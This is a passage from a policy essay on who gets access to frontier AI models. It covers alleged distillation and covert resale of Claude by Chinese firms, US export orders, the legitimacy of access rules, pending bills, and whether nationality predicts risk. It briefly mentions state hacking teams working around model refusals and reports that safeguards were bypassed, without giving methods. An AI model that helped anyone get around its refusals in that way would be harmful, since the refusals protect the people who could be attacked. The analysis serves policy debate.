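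Foreign state institutions also gain access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a 30-day sweep of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions". The sweep found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had military or other harmful uses.

According to Anthropic, some Chinese users reached Claude without knowing it because the Chinese company Moonshot AI secretly passed customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as those of its own Kimi model. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One user, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese armed forces, uploaded surveillance data about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, allegedly relayed requests involving data from an agency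 linked to Russia's defence ministry.

If Anthropic's account is right, its rules failed to keep Claude from the kind of user they were most clearly meant to exclude. But the failure also let an American company see Chinese and Russian government data, which a chipmaker can't do through a smuggled chip. Farrell and Newman described this surveillance advantage for network hubs.

Resold access is also unreliable, because the provider can close an account at any time. A programmer can tolerate that more easily than a ministry building a public service can. Attempts to detect where users are from may also drive them away. In July, Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, according to a person cited in AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026). The tool had drawn scrutiny for containing code that could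 help identify users linked to China.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation lets a company keep some of a hosted model's abilities after losing its account. The technique is ordinary. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that academics often distil companies' models for research. American developers object when competitors distil their models covertly, on a huge scale and against the terms of service.

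Their accusations grew during 2026. The February figures below come from Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), the June figures from Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, and the later figures from Anthropic's September report.

| Date | Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts |
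| June | Anthropic | Operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab | Over 28.8 million exchanges, 22 April to 5 June, through almost 25,000 accounts |
| September | Anthropic | The same operators | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| September | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges, May to July |
| September | Three US agencies | Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens since late 2024 |

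In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic alleged activity that averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. The September figure for Alibaba averages 1.6 million a day. The two periods overlap, so adding the totals would count some exchanges twice. Closing accounts evidently didn't stop the campaign quickly. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another group.

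The agencies' figure is in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If each exchange with Alibaba's operators averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 150 billion. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens, more than 200 times as many, for the initial training of its Qwen3 models in 2025. Claude's answers therefore can't have replaced most of that data, but they could still have helped a great deal in the later stages of training, when developers use far fewer examples to teach a model to reason and use tools.

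Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter. On 27 July, the Chinese government first replied directly to American officials' accusation that Moonshot had distilled US models to build Kimi K3. A spokesperson for the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the charges "lack any actual evidence" and accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). The ministry also cited years of Chinese basic research and the very short time between American and Chinese releases.

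The three agencies (the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published their accusations in September. They called the companies' tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. None of the six companies immediately commented.

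Whether the allocations can last depends largely on how far Chinese progress relies on distillation. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. If they are right, American developers could widen their lead by protecting their models better, but this would achieve much less if Chinese developers rely mostly on their own research.

The agencies said that Moonshot had used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 was publicly available for only about 19 days between its launch on 9 June and K3's release on 16 July. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers to improve a nearly finished model, but it could hardly have built K3 mainly from them. It may have distilled older models for longer. The short interval therefore gives the ministry's argument some support but does not disprove the agencies' specific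 charge.

Even successful distillation seems to produce a copy weaker than the original. In an April memorandum, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that foreign developers couldn't reproduce the full capabilities of American models this way but could sell similar models for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A cheaper and slightly worse model may be all that most customers want. Anthropic says the original's safeguards do not carry over, so the copy may also lack them.

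Restricted release appears to have worked better than country lists. Anthropic said it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only vetted users could access. It may have missed some, but it detected a great many against its public models.

American law offers little help to companies when competitors copy their models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, reports that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that the companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

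American companies also disagree about what the government should do. In a letter published in July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, asked policymakers to use targeted measures against unlawful copying and leave ordinary distillation alone. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face co-signed the letter. The split partly follows the companies' commercial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI, which pushed hardest for action, sell access to closed models, while Nvidia benefits when more companies train and run their own models.

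### How far behind the substitutes are

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Most leading Chinese models in that period were open-weight, so this is also a reasonable estimate of how long users waited to download a model comparable to the best closed one. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind.

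An average gap hides large differences between tasks. A tax office that uses a model to summarise letters may not notice a seven-month gap, but a team looking for software flaws with a seven-month-old model may miss some that an attacker with a newer one can find.

Chinese models have spread furthest where American companies don't sell. In January 2026, Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of AI use at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, none of which is on the three American companies' lists of supported regions. In several African countries, including Ethiopia, the share was between 11% and 14%. Microsoft is a competitor and had to estimate use it couldn't observe directly, but the pattern is consistent with excluded users turning to other suppliers.

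Chinese models also have users in the United States. According to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce, nearly 200 American start-ups urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, arguing that losing them would make American companies less competitive. A ban would be hard to enforce against copies that companies already have.

This supply depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their models and on Beijing letting them. Neither is certain. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model in 2025. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, July 2026) describes both the United States and China as tightening their control over frontier models.

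China has had a legal basis for such control since 2020, when it added some AI technologies to its list of restricted exports. In April 2026, it also used its power over foreign investment to order the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore. The order resembles Anthropic's ownership rule in reverse, since Beijing considered where the company came from as well as where it was registered.

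Beijing can restrict future releases but can't recall published weights, so neither country can suddenly cut off a foreign ministry that runs an open model on its own computers. A ministry that uses the same model through a Chinese company's servers still depends on a foreign supplier, which could cut off its access.

### How long less computing power delays a country

Suppose a leading country has just enough computing power to train a model with a given ability, such as finding a certain class of software flaw. A second country has a tenth as much. Better training methods will eventually let the second country train a model with that ability on the chips it already has.

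*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, after *t* years the second country's chips can do 0.1 × 6ᵗ times the work that the leader's could do at the start. They match the leader's starting level when 0.1 × 6ᵗ = 1, so *t* = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

This assumes that both countries learn of new methods at the same time, that the second country's computing power stays constant, and that it has the data and engineers it needs. It also leaves out the time a training run takes. Different assumptions would change the delay considerably.

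| Assumption | Delay |
|---|---|
| Efficiency improves sixfold a year | 15 months |
| Efficiency improves only threefold a year | 25 months |
| Sixfold, but the second country learns of each method six months late | 21 months |
| Sixfold, and the second country also triples its computing power each year | 10 months |

But the leader benefits from the same improvements, so by the time the second country reaches the leader's original ability, the leader can train with ten times as much effective computing power. If neither country adds chips, the second stays 15 months behind indefinitely.

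If the leader also triples its computing power every year while the second country adds nothing, the delay grows. The second country would match today's frontier in 15 months. It would match the level the leader reaches in one year about 23 months after the leader does, and the level the leader reaches in two years about 30 months after.

The calculation roughly fits the Chinese case. A 2025 Epoch AI survey of large AI clusters found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of five to one. With sixfold annual progress, that ratio implies a delay of about 11 months, somewhat longer than the seven-month average. Distillation, rented or smuggled chips, and Chinese developers' engineering skill could each explain part of the difference. But the survey covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

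### What other governments did after June 2026

Allied leaders reacted angrily to the June cutoff. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called it a "wake-up call", and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged countries to diversify their sources of AI, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) described the episode as confirming European fears of an American "kill switch" and boosting Europe's campaign for technological independence.

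Some public bodies were already buying from European companies. The News International reported that Germany's armed forces had rejected contracts with Palantir over control of their data, and that French and German intelligence agencies were working with European companies. The story appeared a week after the cutoff, and military purchases usually take far longer than a week, so these decisions probably had earlier causes. They also concern data analysis software more than frontier models.

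Agreements in the following weeks suggest that allies were seeking backup American suppliers rather than abandoning American AI. OpenAI announced its access partnerships with allied governments and EU institutions ten days after the cutoff. These partnerships give a government an alternative if it loses one company's models, but they don't protect it against another order from Washington, which could cover OpenAI as easily as Anthropic.

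Many of the large investments in domestic AI began before June, so they can't be responses to the cutoff.

- **Europe:** The EU announced €20 billion for very large AI computing centres in February 2025 and has since enlarged the plan. In September 2025, the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, a French developer that European officials promote as their main alternative to the American companies.
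- **Japan:** The government was planning about ¥1 trillion (roughly $6 billion) over five years for domestic AI by the end of 2025.
- **India:** The government approved a programme worth about $1.2 billion in 2024, much of it for subsidised computing power.
- **The Gulf:** The Emirates and Saudi Arabia chose to secure large supplies of American chips, on terms that tied them more closely to Washington.

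These sums are small beside what American companies spend. Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital investment for 2026, though much of that was not for training frontier models. A government doesn't have to match Amazon if it only wants a good model for its own agencies, but it probably needs to spend on that scale to stay at the frontier.

Most of these projects also depend on Nvidia chips. A French ministry that replaces Claude with a Mistral model running in France no longer has to worry that an American company will close its account, but it still needs American chips when it expands or replaces its data centre. Being among the countries that can buy these chips freely therefore matters more to Europe as it builds more of its own AI.

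Governments that were really defecting would cancel American contracts, move important services to other models and accept lower quality or higher prices. A new data centre or partnership is weaker evidence of defection, because a government can use it to bargain for better American terms.

### Five American reversals

The US government has often changed its access rules. The count below includes restrictions that it withdrew, suspended or relaxed between January 2025 and December 2026, but excludes informal requests to companies and drafts, such as the global licensing plan of March 2026.

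| Restriction | Began | Relaxed or withdrawn | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country caps in the diffusion rule | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months |
| Halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | April 2025 | July 2025 | 3 months |
| Affiliates rule | September 2025 | November 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Presumption of denial for H200-class chips to China | October 2022 | January 2026 | Over 3 years |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | 18 days |

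Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. After the US government agreed to license it again, the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it. The authorities apparently wanted to support Chinese suppliers, and may have doubted that American permission would last.

All five changes made access easier, but in November 2026 the government restricted rented computing power and required licences for chip exports to Malaysia, Thailand and several other countries. A Malaysian company that planned a data centre in early 2025 has therefore faced a cap that never took effect, then no cap, and now a licence requirement. A data centre takes years to build and pay for, and its owner can't know which rules will apply when it needs new chips.

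The changes had reasons. The diffusion rule came from a previous administration, officials suspended the affiliates rule as part of a trade truce, and Anthropic improved Fable 5's safeguards before the controls on it ended. But a foreign buyer still has to allow for further changes, whatever the reason.

Countries' relative access to chips has been steadier than the individual rules. American companies have had the easiest access throughout, and China has never had free access to the best chips. Private rules have lasted too. Anthropic, for example, has kept its ownership rule for 15 months. Most of the changes have affected the countries in between, the ones Washington most needs to persuade to keep buying American technology.

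### Why dependence could persist

Leaks and reversals don't necessarily end dependence. Computing power is concentrated in a few countries, and so are the people who know how to train frontier models. A government can buy chips within a year if someone will sell them, but it can't build an experienced research team that quickly. Many of the best researchers will prefer to work where they have the most chips, which makes the concentration hard to break up.

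The conduct of Chinese companies gives this view some support. Moonshot and DeepSeek are among the strongest developers outside the United States, yet both allegedly sent their own customers' requests to Claude. According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude to help build the systems it uses to develop its own models. If companies like these still want American models, most governments will find those models even harder to replace. But Moonshot and DeepSeek also allegedly saved Claude's answers for training, so they may have wanted the data more than the better service.

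A short lead can also have lasting effects. Once Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing fix a software flaw, it stays fixed, even after everyone else gets an equally good model. An intelligence agency with the same head start could break into foreign systems and remain there long after the lead is gone. And if better models speed up AI research, today's leading developer may find it easier to stay ahead.

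These arguments apply mainly to frontier models. Countries outside the favoured group will probably get any particular ability within a year or two, unless developers stop publishing models or progress in efficiency slows sharply. A government that mainly needs translation can wait for a good open model, download it and keep it. Waiting is much riskier for a government whose power grid faces attackers with the newest models, because the attackers may have better ones by the time it catches up.

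## Who has the right to decide, and by what procedure

A government that can't wait for a downloadable model needs someone in the United States to give it access to a current one. Suppose Kenya's electricity company applies to use a restricted model and is turned down. Kenyan officials might call the refusal illegitimate, which could mean three things: that whoever refused had no legal power to do so, that the process was unfair, or that there was no good reason to make Kenyans bear the consequences.

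### Three meanings of "legitimate"

A decision has legal authority if the law gives the decision-maker the power to make it. It follows a fair procedure if the people it affects can learn the rule in advance, get reasons and have the decision reconsidered. It is justified to those people if they could reasonably accept the reasons, even if they would have preferred another result. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a theory of morality on a similar idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

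Anthropic has the legal authority to set its ownership rule, because an American company may generally choose its customers. The procedure is open, since Anthropic published the rule and its reasons, but one-sided, since Anthropic also wrote the rule, applies it and hears the complaints. How well the rule is justified depends on the customer. A subsidiary of a Chinese military supplier has little reason to complain, but a Chinese-owned lender in Singapore that wants help with customer emails loses access because of what other companies might do. Anthropic can answer that it has no easy way to tell the two apart.

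The diffusion rule had firm legal authority but a weaker procedure. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual duty to take public comments first and from much of the usual court review, so BIS could lawfully issue the rule and ask for comments afterwards. Publishing it as a regulation still gave companies about four months to prepare and let Poland see its rank and object. But BIS never explained publicly why Portugal ranked below Spain, so the Portuguese could not judge its reasons.

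The unpublished order that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 had doubtful legal authority and gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply. In the wording quoted by the Center for American Progress, President Trump's executive order of 2 June states only that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, so Commerce could still look for authority in another law.

The June order may still have been easier to justify to foreigners than the other two rules. If Fable 5's safeguards were dangerously weak, a German hospital had good reason to want the model withdrawn, since criminals could have used it to attack the hospital. But that is a reason to withdraw the model from everyone, and the order named only foreigners.

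### Four views of who should decide

One view is that a seller owes nobody access. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick imagines that you lend your bus to a group of people for a year and they come to depend on it. He argues that when you want it back, the effect on them doesn't entitle them to a vote. By this reasoning, a ministry that has built its work around Claude has no claim to keep it beyond what its contract promises.

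Nozick thinks ownership has limits, so someone who owns the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever they like. A country under cyberattack might argue that the owner of a frontier model is in the same position. Nozick would probably answer with his example of a researcher who invents a drug and sells it only on his own terms, which leaves nobody worse off than they would have been without the drug. That answer works well for a translation model but less well for a model that finds software flaws, because progress in such models also helps attackers. A hospital without access could then be worse off than if nobody had built them.

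Others think elected governments should decide. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in November that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). In March, OpenAI's Sam Altman took a similar position on military operations. In a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt, he said employees might approve of one operation and not another, but told them, "You don't get to weigh in on that." Voters can remove a government, a power that customers don't have over a company's chief executive.

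But Kenyans can't vote in American elections either. An elected government may have more reason than a company to neglect foreigners, because it answers to its own citizens while the company wants foreign customers. Supporters can reply that governments at least have established ways of dealing with each other, such as treaties and embassies. Those help Britain more than Kenya, which has less to offer Washington, and even Britain failed to get an exemption in June.

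"Elected government" can mean either a legislature that passes a law after public debate or a cabinet member who signs a private letter. In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns, but argued that Congress should set the rules for evaluating frontier models (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

A third view gives foreigners a say. The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government, which philosophers call the all-affected principle. Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle has to include everyone whom any possible option might affect, because nobody knows whom a decision will affect until they know which option will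 win. Taken seriously, the principle would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost every decision.

Many readers will take that as a reason to reject the principle, but Goodin keeps it and looks for practical substitutes, such as limiting what a country may do to outsiders or making it compensate them. A hearing for foreign applicants would be a modest substitute.

Other philosophers narrow the principle to people whom a decision binds. Arash Abizadeh argued in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that a state must justify its border controls to foreigners as well as citizens, because it uses force against both. David Miller replied in 2010 that stopping someone from entering one country is not coercion if they still have adequate options. Under the narrower principle, a distributor in Malaysia has a strong claim, because the US government can punish it for reselling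 a chip. A Kenyan hospital that Anthropic turns down faces no punishment, and on Miller's reasoning its complaint depends on what else it can use. The quality of substitutes therefore matters morally as well as strategically.

The last view is that states may put their own security first. Goodin defends it in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), arguing that people everywhere are safer if each state looks after its own population, much as patients do better when each has an assigned doctor. This could justify a commerce secretary who clears American power companies before foreign ones in an emergency. But it also implies that if a state can't protect its people, other states inherit some of the responsibility, just as another doctor should step in when the assigned one can't treat a patient.

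Officials can also use "national security" to hide other motives. Calvert (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours business, criticises the Defense Department's case against Anthropic for its "flimsy allegations" in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*. Officials do sometimes have to act quickly on evidence they can't publish, but a court or a congressional committee can examine that evidence after the emergency.

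### Anthropic's standard for government intervention

Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block dangerous models. It had published a proposal for such a power by 10 June, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, so it held this position before it lost its products. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on 12 June, says that a statute should set out how the government uses this power, and that the process should be fair, clear, transparent and based on technical facts. Anthropic said the June order failed this standard. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, so each part of its claim needs checking.

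The order was statutory only in a weak sense. Commerce cited an export law, but no law set out how to decide whether an AI model was too dangerous to stay on the market. The order also wasn't transparent. The letter contained no detailed explanation of the security concern, and the government has published neither its evaluation nor the full terms of the settlement. Although the order clearly identified whom Anthropic had to exclude, it didn't make clear what would end the restriction.

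Whether the order was fair depends partly on what happened before it. Ninety minutes is far too short to contest evidence, but if David Sacks is right that officials had already asked for a fix, the company had some warning and a chance to avoid the order. The order also raises a separate question of fairness between companies, because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other developers' models with similar abilities.

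The technical basis is also in dispute. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model whose safeguards can't be bypassed, and that the industry could hardly release anything if one narrow bypass were enough for a recall. This is a good objection to a zero-bypass standard, but it doesn't rule out a standard based on how much harm a bypass makes possible. The senators asked the administration how it would distinguish between isolated bypasses, weaknesses a developer can fix, and abilities that create an unacceptable risk.

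The senators also asked about notice, the chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines and appeals. They asked about changes that officials request informally while raising the possibility of export controls. They wanted answers within 30 days, but according to Conner, the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models as of mid-October.

### The same standard applied to Anthropic

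No statute governs how Anthropic picks its customers, so the closest equivalent to one is a written rule adopted in advance. The rest of the standard applies to a company fairly well. The comparison below also includes the two government measures.

| Measure | Notice | Reasons | Way to challenge a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Published | General reasons, none for each country | Complaint to Anthropic |
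| Selection for Anthropic's cyber programme | Conditions published, but changeable | General reasons for vetting | New application after seven days |
| Diffusion rule | About four months | General reasons, none for each country's rank | Appeal within Commerce for a refused licence |
| June 2026 order | About 90 minutes | No details in the letter | Negotiation or a lawsuit |

The ownership rule provides much better notice and reasons than the June order, but it is weakest in how Anthropic applies it. The user who passed one identity check and failed another within two weeks had no obvious way to learn what had changed. A firm in Albania with a parent company in Kosovo could read the rule and still not know why Kosovo is an unsupported region.

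Selection for restricted models is less transparent. Anthropic did not name most of Project Glasswing's June entrants and dropped its guidance about applicants' legal environment, so an applicant in Nairobi can't tell whether Kenyan law still affects its application. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion, though it would surely criticise a law about its own models that included such a term.

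Anthropic has a reasonable defence. It can't fine or imprison anyone, and most customers it refuses can go to a competitor. Detailed explanations could also help a spy pass the next check. But the argument from competition fails if no competitor offers an equally good model or if they all exclude the same people. And the company can keep its detection methods secret from customers while still letting an independent reviewer see the evidence and overturn mistakes. It could limit that review to its strongest restricted models, where a wrong refusal does the most harm.

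### The bills in Congress

Congress looked far from agreement in September, when Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. By 4 December there were three serious proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

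| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who evaluates models | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government staff inside the companies | Binding standards, liability and possible limits on the pace of development |

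The FRONTIER Act has changed a great deal since July. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the July version let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. That version would also have overridden state laws immediately, although the private system for checking companies would have taken years to set up. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026). According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold, so a revised bill that kept it could miss some very capable models.

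Any of the three would give the government a clearer statutory basis than it had in June, but grounding decisions in technical facts will be harder. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the main requirements in OpenAI's proposal for federal rules relied on evaluation methods that did not yet exist. Congress's bills could have the same problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which gives officials some time to develop methods, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The first use of the new law might therefore closely resemble the June order.

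Anthropic might write its standard into law through a draft bill, which it had been circulating to lawmakers before Politico published it on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the draft would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model.

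The thresholds are not unusual. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined catastrophic risk with very similar figures, though it counted serious injuries as well as deaths. But a process can be clear and fair to the company while giving the public too little protection. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise its draft bill after the criticism.

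Foreign users would benefit from these bills only indirectly. An order that blocks a model's release applies to Americans and foreigners alike, so Commerce would have less need to use export law as a substitute for a recall, though it still could. The five senators asked how the administration would avoid cutting off allied users, mainly because those users might switch to Chinese models. That concern gives Washington a reason to treat foreign customers well while it has competitors, but little guidance on what it owes them.

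The bills' prospects are uncertain. Only one of them, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican backer. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump could veto whatever they pass.

### The Manchester Compact and lower-income countries

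Burnham wants an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. It would have four parts. People should be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good, especially in science and medicine, and stay "out of the hands of bad actors".

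Britain is seeking an international agreement on AI regulation before introducing its own AI bill, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs both the United States and China. The two countries would probably find it easier to agree on keeping humans in control than on who may buy which model.

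None of the four parts promises any country access. The only part that deals with users is meant to keep out bad actors, and it leaves open who counts as one. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which could help a government judge the models available to it but won't give it access to any others.

In June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to the G7, and Constantin reports that Canada supported the idea. The G20 would be a broader forum. Its members include Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union. Kenya would have some representation through the African Union, but no seat of its own.

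In March 2024, the United Nations General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American-led resolution that called for closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries. A Chinese-led resolution that July called for more help building AI capacity and a "non-discriminatory business environment", which can also be read as criticism of American export controls. Neither resolution is binding. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by a UN advisory body, found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none of seven prominent international AI initiatives. It proposed a global fund to help provide computing power, data and training.

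These documents predate the trusted-access programmes, so they barely address who should get a restricted cyber model. A poor country could make two claims today. It could ask for the same treatment as a rich country with equal security, which would cost the companies little, or it could ask for money and training to meet the security requirements. Meeting the second claim would cost more, and the claim is harder to base on fair procedure, but without help many public hospitals would fail an impartial security test.

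### The comparison with nuclear supply

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, pairs restriction with a promise of access. Countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. The parties must also consider the needs of developing countries. The five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

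A similar AI agreement might guarantee hosted access to countries that accept rules on security and misuse. Kenya would know what it had to do to qualify, and Washington could not cut it off over a trade dispute. No current access rule for frontier AI guarantees this. The diffusion rule came closest. It let a country double its chip cap by aligning its policies with Washington's, but BIS could change those terms on its own.

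The nuclear bargain has also disappointed many of the countries that accepted it. Its written promise of access did not keep politics out of nuclear supply. India used a research reactor supplied by Canada for peaceful purposes to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Supplier countries then formed a group to coordinate their export controls, and buyers complained that it restricted trade they had a right to. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which had never signed the treaty.

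The comparison with nuclear safeguards has deeper problems. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal containers, and most reactor fuel needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. But finding a flaw in a hospital's software takes the same skill whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it, and a thief can copy a model's weights while leaving the originals in place. Hosted access would make monitoring easier because the provider can record every request, but a foreign company would then be the inspector instead of an international agency.

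Another difference is that the countries that joined the nuclear treaty agreed to its unequal terms, at least formally, whereas Ethiopia was not asked before Anthropic left it off its list. An AI treaty would also have to bind companies, which own the models and can change access terms much faster than governments can renegotiate a treaty.

A smaller nuclear institution may be easier to copy. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal supply and can't buy fuel elsewhere. Several governments could similarly host a strong model for hospitals and power companies that lost access to their usual one in a political dispute. The governments would have to replace the model often, because one good enough to defend a power grid this year might not be next year.

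## Whether national sorting helps or hinders safety restrictions

A reserve model for hospitals would still need a rule for keeping attackers out. The governments running it could assess what each applicant planned to do and how well it protected its accounts, or they could reject everyone from certain countries. A safety-motivated restriction sorts users by how likely they are to cause harm. A geopolitical restriction, which sorts them by state, would exclude the same people only if nationality were a very good guide to risk.

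Banning a whole country rarely makes sense as a safety measure, because nearly all users everywhere are harmless. Even if attackers are twice as common in one country as in another, a ban on that country will mostly affect people who would never have attacked anyone. The ban makes sense only if attackers are far more common there, they have trouble getting access another way, and checking applicants directly works less well than the ban.

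### Where nationality is a guide to risk

Some governments employ teams of hackers who can spend weeks looking for a way around a model's refusal, so a company has good reason to deny them any access to the model.

Attackers abroad are also harder to punish. The FBI can arrest a hacker in Ohio, but Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, so an American indictment of a Russian in Moscow may do little more than limit that person's travel. Withholding the AI tool matters more when the threat of prison doesn't deter an attacker.

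Chinese law links the state to the risk even more directly. Since 2021, companies in China have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. If a router maker in Shenzhen used Mythos only to check its own routers, Chinese officials could still learn of a serious flaw before customers abroad had a fix. A check on the company's conduct would miss that risk because the company would have done nothing wrong.

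Theft is another reason to check nationality, since a foreign intelligence service could use a customer or an employee to copy a model. After the June order, the news site Parameter reported that a China-linked entity might have gained unauthorised access to Mythos. That is weak evidence, and a thief with stolen American credentials would pass a nationality check.

These arguments support keeping out organisations that a few hostile states control. They provide no reason to exclude a Canadian water company.

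### Where it misleads

Many attackers are domestic. Scattered Spider, the group that US investigators blame for the 2023 attacks on two Las Vegas casino companies, consisted largely of young English speakers, several of them American. A ban on foreign users would have let the American members keep their accounts.

Many defenders are abroad, and their work protects Americans too. The lead developer of curl, a file-transfer program built into billions of devices, lives in Sweden. If he misses a flaw because he can't use the best model, hospitals in Ohio and Stockholm run the same faulty code. Because countries share software, it is difficult for one to keep a defensive advantage to itself without becoming less safe.

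### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A million people use a model that is good at finding software flaws, 400,000 of them American and 600,000 foreign. The users include 10,000 defenders (4,000 American and 6,000 foreign) who need the model's full abilities for security work. A hundred users are attackers: 30 American criminals, 50 foreign criminals and 20 foreigners who work for hostile states. Foreign users are about one and a half times as likely as American users to be attackers, but attackers are rare in both groups, at about one in 8,600 foreigners and one in 13,300 Americans.

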